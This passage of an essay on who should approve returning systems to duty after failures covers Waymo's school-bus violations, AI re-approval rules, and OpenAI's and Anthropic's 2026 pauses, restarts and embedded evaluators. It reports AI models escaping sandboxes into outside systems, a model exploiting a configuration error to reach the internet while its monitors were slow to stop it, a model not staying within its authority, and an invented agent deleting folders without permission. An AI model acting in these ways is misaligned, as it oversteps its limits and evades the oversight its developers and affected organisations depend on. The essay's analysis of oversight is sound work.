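| Trigger | What the company withdraws | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|
| One car illegally passes a bus while a child is crossing or about to cross | The whole fleet, during school-bus hours | Engineers reproduce the failure, repair it and repeat the stages |
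| Three illegal passes within a block of 8,000 encounters | The whole fleet, during school-bus hours | The same |
| Two illegal passes in one district within 30 days | All cars in that district, during school-bus hours | The company explains both, then completes 300 encounters there under supervisors without an illegal pass |
| A remote assistant wrongly clears one car to pass a bus | The assistants' power to release cars stopped at school buses | The car also has to detect that the lights are off and the stop arm is in |
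| The company's logs omit a violation that a district recorded | Permission to add cars or cities | The company finds out why and searches for other missing cases |

A block of 8,000 encounters takes about four weeks. At the agreed rate, the fleet would average 0.8 illegal passes per block and reach three, the number that triggers a halt, in about 5% of blocks. The company would therefore face an unnecessary halt roughly once in two school years. If the true rate were ten times the agreed rate, the fleet would trigger a halt in 99% of blocks.

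Raising the trigger to four passes would cut unnecessary halts to about 1% of blocks, but it would miss more real problems. At five times the agreed rate, a trigger of four would catch the problem in 57% of blocks, compared with 76% for a trigger of three. Three is the better choice here because a wrong return puts children at risk, while a wrong halt mostly causes expense and inconvenience.

Under these rules, Waymo would have taken its cars off Austin's roads during school-bus hours in November 2025, after the second violation that month at the latest. It would have had to stop everywhere only if the fleet-wide triggers were also met. After January 12, the assistants could no longer have released a stopped car by answering "No".

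Before the cars could return, the district required a guarantee that they would obey the law, which no amount of testing can provide. A requirement of 300 encounters without an illegal pass is weaker, but both sides can check whether the company has met it.

A company under such rules has a reason to overlook borderline cases, so it should not be the only one counting violations. In Austin, a contractor reviews the video from the buses and the district's police decide which cases are violations. Most other places where robotaxis drive don't have cameras on every bus, so the regulator there would need to inspect a random sample of the company's recordings.

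## Who decides on the return

Waymo decided for itself that its cars could keep driving in Austin during school-bus hours. The school district disagreed but could not overrule it. Whoever approves a return to duty has to understand the evidence and should have little to gain from either decision. Few people meet both conditions, because those who know an operator best usually manage or own it.

| Who signs | What they know | Interest in a quick return | How the operator can appeal |
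|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | The person's daily work, but little about how other workplaces handle the same error | Strong when the shift is short of staff | A grievance through the employer or union |
| Independent examiner | How the person does in a short test against a common standard | Weak, unless the employer chooses and pays the examiner | A retest, or a complaint to the authority that appointed the examiner |
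| Joint committee | What management and staff each know about the case | Mixed, since the members want different things | The operator's side already has a vote |
| Maker | The design, the repair and the test results | Strong, because an idle system earns nothing | No need for one, since the maker judges its own product |
| Regulator | Many similar cases, but often only the maker's account of this one | Weak, and an accident after the return would bring blame | A tribunal or court |

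A signer's interest can change the decision even if the signer is honest. If a wrong return is nineteen times as bad as a wrong exclusion, the system should return only if the chance that it is still unfit is below 5%. A company bears the full cost of keeping a fit system idle, but perhaps only a quarter of the harm an unfit one does, because most of that harm falls on strangers. For the company, a wrong return is then only 4.75 times as bad as a wrong exclusion, so it would accept a chance of up to 17% (1/5.75 ≈ 0.17). A regulator may be stricter. If it feels all the blame for a wrong return but only a quarter of the loss from a wrong exclusion, it will require the chance to be below about 1.3% (0.25/19.25 ≈ 0.013).

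Appeals mostly protect operators from being wrongly kept off duty. A pilot who loses a certificate after an FAA re-examination can appeal to the NTSB, and a train driver can take a railroad's decision to a federal review board. The people put at risk when an operator is wrongly returned to duty rarely have a similar right. British health care is an exception, because the Professional Standards Authority can challenge a tribunal's decision in court if it considers the decision too lenient to protect the public.

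It is usually best for the person's line manager or the system's maker to prepare the case for return, and for someone who doesn't share their interest in the outcome to approve it. Boeing did much of the analysis for returning the 737 MAX to service, and the FAA approved the return. The law often leaves both the preparation and the approval to the maker.

### When changed software needs approval again

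Suppose a hospital's AI tool for marking collapsed lungs on X-rays misses several on images from a new scanner, and the maker trains it further on such images. The hospital's location and what the maker planned in advance determine whether anyone outside the company has to approve the repaired version.

The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to go through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. The provider has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Providers rarely plan repairs for errors they did not foresee, so whether a repair requires a new assessment usually depends on whether it affects compliance. Further training of the X-ray tool probably does, since it could change the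 tool's accuracy on every image.

For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, the provider carries out the new assessment itself. Makers of medical devices usually also need an outside certification body. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, which gives providers a reason to prefer small repairs.

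The EU and Japan apply UN Regulation 156 to software updates for road vehicles. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for how it manages updates. Before each update, it must determine whether the change affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval, the official approval of the model. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. If not, it records its reasoning and releases the update. A repair to faulty automatic braking would need the authority's approval, but a repair to the music player would not. In less clear cases, the manufacturer is the first to judge whether the authority needs to review the update.

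The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers get approval for some changes before making them. A predetermined change control plan describes the future changes, the tests each must pass, and the risks. If the plan for the X-ray tool covers training on images from new scanners, the maker can train the tool on them and release it without asking again, but only if it passes the agreed tests. A repair outside the plan needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

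Like a withdrawal trigger, such a plan sets the standard in advance, but the maker wrote the plan before anyone knew about the error. Its tests may be the ones that missed the error, so the maker should add similar cases before relying on them.

American vehicle recalls give the manufacturer the most discretion. Once a manufacturer decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, it must report the defect to NHTSA within five working days. It then chooses whether to repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the owner, and it designs any repair. NHTSA usually judges the remedy only after it is in the cars, as it did with Waymo.

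### OpenAI's two restarts

None of these rules required OpenAI or Anthropic to get outside approval before they resumed training unreleased models in 2026. Each company decided on its own to stop, set its own conditions for resuming, and judged whether it had met them.

In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got out of their restricted environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from working in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes how staff then reviewed the workloads one by one. Some resumed under new controls, and others had to change first.

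OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published this account, while smaller runs tested the safeguards. Separately, OpenAI had concluded on August 7 that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and had paused any work on it that did not meet stricter security rules. Much of that work was still paused on August 18. Safety and alignment research was to resume first.

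Clearing workloads individually is good practice, because the company can restart the ones it has evidence are safe without having to show that they all are. But OpenAI wrote the requirements, did the repairs and decided when they were good enough. Its account contains no test results for the restarts and does not name anyone who approved them. OpenAI later said, based on its own retrospective tests, that the "production safeguards" on its released products would have prevented the July incident (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

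On September 20, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run did not stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether it should have. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, they shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

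In August, OpenAI had described a procedure for the most serious alerts, under which staff were supposed to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Either this alert was not among the most serious, or the procedure failed. The August repairs had improved detection, but better detection doesn't help if the people who receive the alerts don't know whether to act. The company should have rehearsed pausing the activity before it cleared a restart.

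OpenAI paused its most capable models again. This time it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Business Standard reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave them limited internet access. OpenAI repaired these, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed training on October 1, eleven days after the pause began, and intends to keep the models off the internet during training until it considers its safeguards adequate.

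That restriction is the most reassuring part of the decision because it does not depend on the models behaving well. However, it works only if the isolation holds, and the isolation had failed twice in three months.

OpenAI concluded that its tests had found no way to get online that was both easy and undetectable by its monitors, The Tribune reports. That doesn't rule out a hidden route that takes some effort, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. A capable agent may well make the effort, and in September the run continued for hours even though the monitors noticed.

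OpenAI disclosed the restart on October 23, so nobody outside could have objected beforehand. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had published a summary of their review of OpenAI's monitoring, in which they found several weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. The review ended on August 11, so it is not evidence about the October restart, but it does show that two outside researchers could find, in three weeks, problems that the company had missed.

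OpenAI has since introduced a central system, Control Room, that can stop any research workload within 35 seconds of an instruction. If Control Room fails, models can't run until it is working again. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that every workload in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough. These changes remove the mechanical cause of the September delay, but a person or another model still has to decide to stop the run.

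### Anthropic's pause and a release that OpenAI shelved

Anthropic also made its own decision to resume. In July, it halted external cybersecurity evaluations after finding that its models had got into real organisations' systems. For several weeks, it paused training it considered higher-risk, and it wrote on August 31 that most of this training had resumed. It later temporarily removed live internet access from its internal evaluations, according to the Indian newspaper Madhyamam.

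The company had once promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, but it withdrew that promise in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its pause in July was therefore voluntary, and a company that decides for itself when to pause can also choose a weaker standard for resuming.

Makers sometimes refuse to release their own models. In late September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. This is the best evidence that a company can judge its own product strictly even when doing so is expensive. But the decision became public within days of the second pause, when OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny, so it may not predict what the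 company would do under less.

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. Managers who approved the monitoring after an embarrassing incident will therefore have a reason to reduce it once things have gone well for a while.

### The case for an outside signature

An outside assessor doesn't lose money while the system is idle and may notice what its builders overlook. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders also need to be present during development. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures, such as how it responds to an alert. An assessor who receives only the finished model can't examine the internal use or the procedures.

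The usual objection to letting outsiders decide is that they know too little and take too long. Their access has often been poor. Three outside researchers had only six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. Companies also worry that evaluators will take secrets to rivals, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

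An outsider's approval can be almost worthless if they have poor access. An outsider who reads only the company's report will probably miss whatever the company's own reviewers missed, yet the public will have more confidence in the system. This is a reason to give outsiders better access rather than do without them.

The objection about speed is strong when a company needs to stop a model or close a security hole, and nobody should have to wait for an outsider's permission then. It is much weaker for a restart. OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, and a team already on site could have checked some of the repairs in that time. Waiting also delays safety research, and competitors may carry on. The company can reduce these drawbacks by first resuming the work that needs neither tools nor network access, and asking for a second signature only on the rest.

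### Embedded evaluators since September

On September 12, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of its own staff, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment by external auditors or evaluators.

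Anthropic announced its first arrangement on October 15. Six METR employees have desks at the company, its laptops, and internal tools much like those its own risk-assessment teams use. They can't see customer data, protected exchanges with lawyers or, normally, the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove material in a few categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Other evaluators get less access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels, and evaluators at the lowest need Anthropic's permission to publish.

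Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company. That removes one obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still hesitate to publish something that would end its access.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with four pilot assessments:

- **Apollo Research** will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
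- **METR** will look for misconduct in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review the tests OpenAI uses to judge its models' behaviour.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that such work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

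Under a further condition, described in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An outsider would have to check this before approving a restart.

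Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for an authority that can give orders. METR can publish a warning, but neither company has announced that it requires an evaluator's approval before putting a model back to work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programmes may achieve little if their findings have little influence on actual decisions.

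Without waiting for a law, the companies could ask the embedded evaluators for a written opinion before resuming work paused for safety reasons, and publish any disagreement when they announce the restart. The company would still decide, but it could no longer overrule a warning without the public knowing. A government may eventually want more. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general calls 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A lawsuit is an expensive way to find out who approved what, and it comes long after the decision to restart.

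### What the signer should write down

Whoever signs off on the return should leave a record with the seven entries a stranger would need to reconstruct the decision. The example continues the invented case of the AI agent that deleted folders without asking their owners, and takes place after the agent's second round of training.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| **Cause** | The agent looked for an owner's name only in the folder's title. We do not know why it learned to do this. |
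| **Remedy** | Further training on cases where the name appears elsewhere. The record gives the exact version of the model and its instructions. |
| **Evidence** | One wrong deletion in 200 new variants that nobody had used in training, and three needless refusals in 200 routine requests. |
| **Remaining doubt** | The failure rate on such variants could be as high as 2.4%. We did not test folders with several owners. |
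| **Limits** | The agent moves folders to a holding area for 30 days and cannot delete anything permanently. |
| **Triggers** | Two wrongly moved folders in a month, or one permanent deletion, takes every copy out of service. |
| **Name** | The head of data storage, who did not work on the repair and can order the agent's withdrawal. |

The signer should write the entry on remaining doubt before deciding on the limits, because each limit should address a particular doubt. In this case, the holding area lets the company reverse a wrong deletion while it learns how often wrong deletions still happen. If a tester or an outside assessor disagreed with the return, the record should also include their reasons in their own words.

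The same seven entries work for a person, although the employer should restrict who can read them and how long they are kept. The approver named must be an individual with the authority to refuse, because if the entry reads "The safety team approved it", a later investigator won't know whom to ask.
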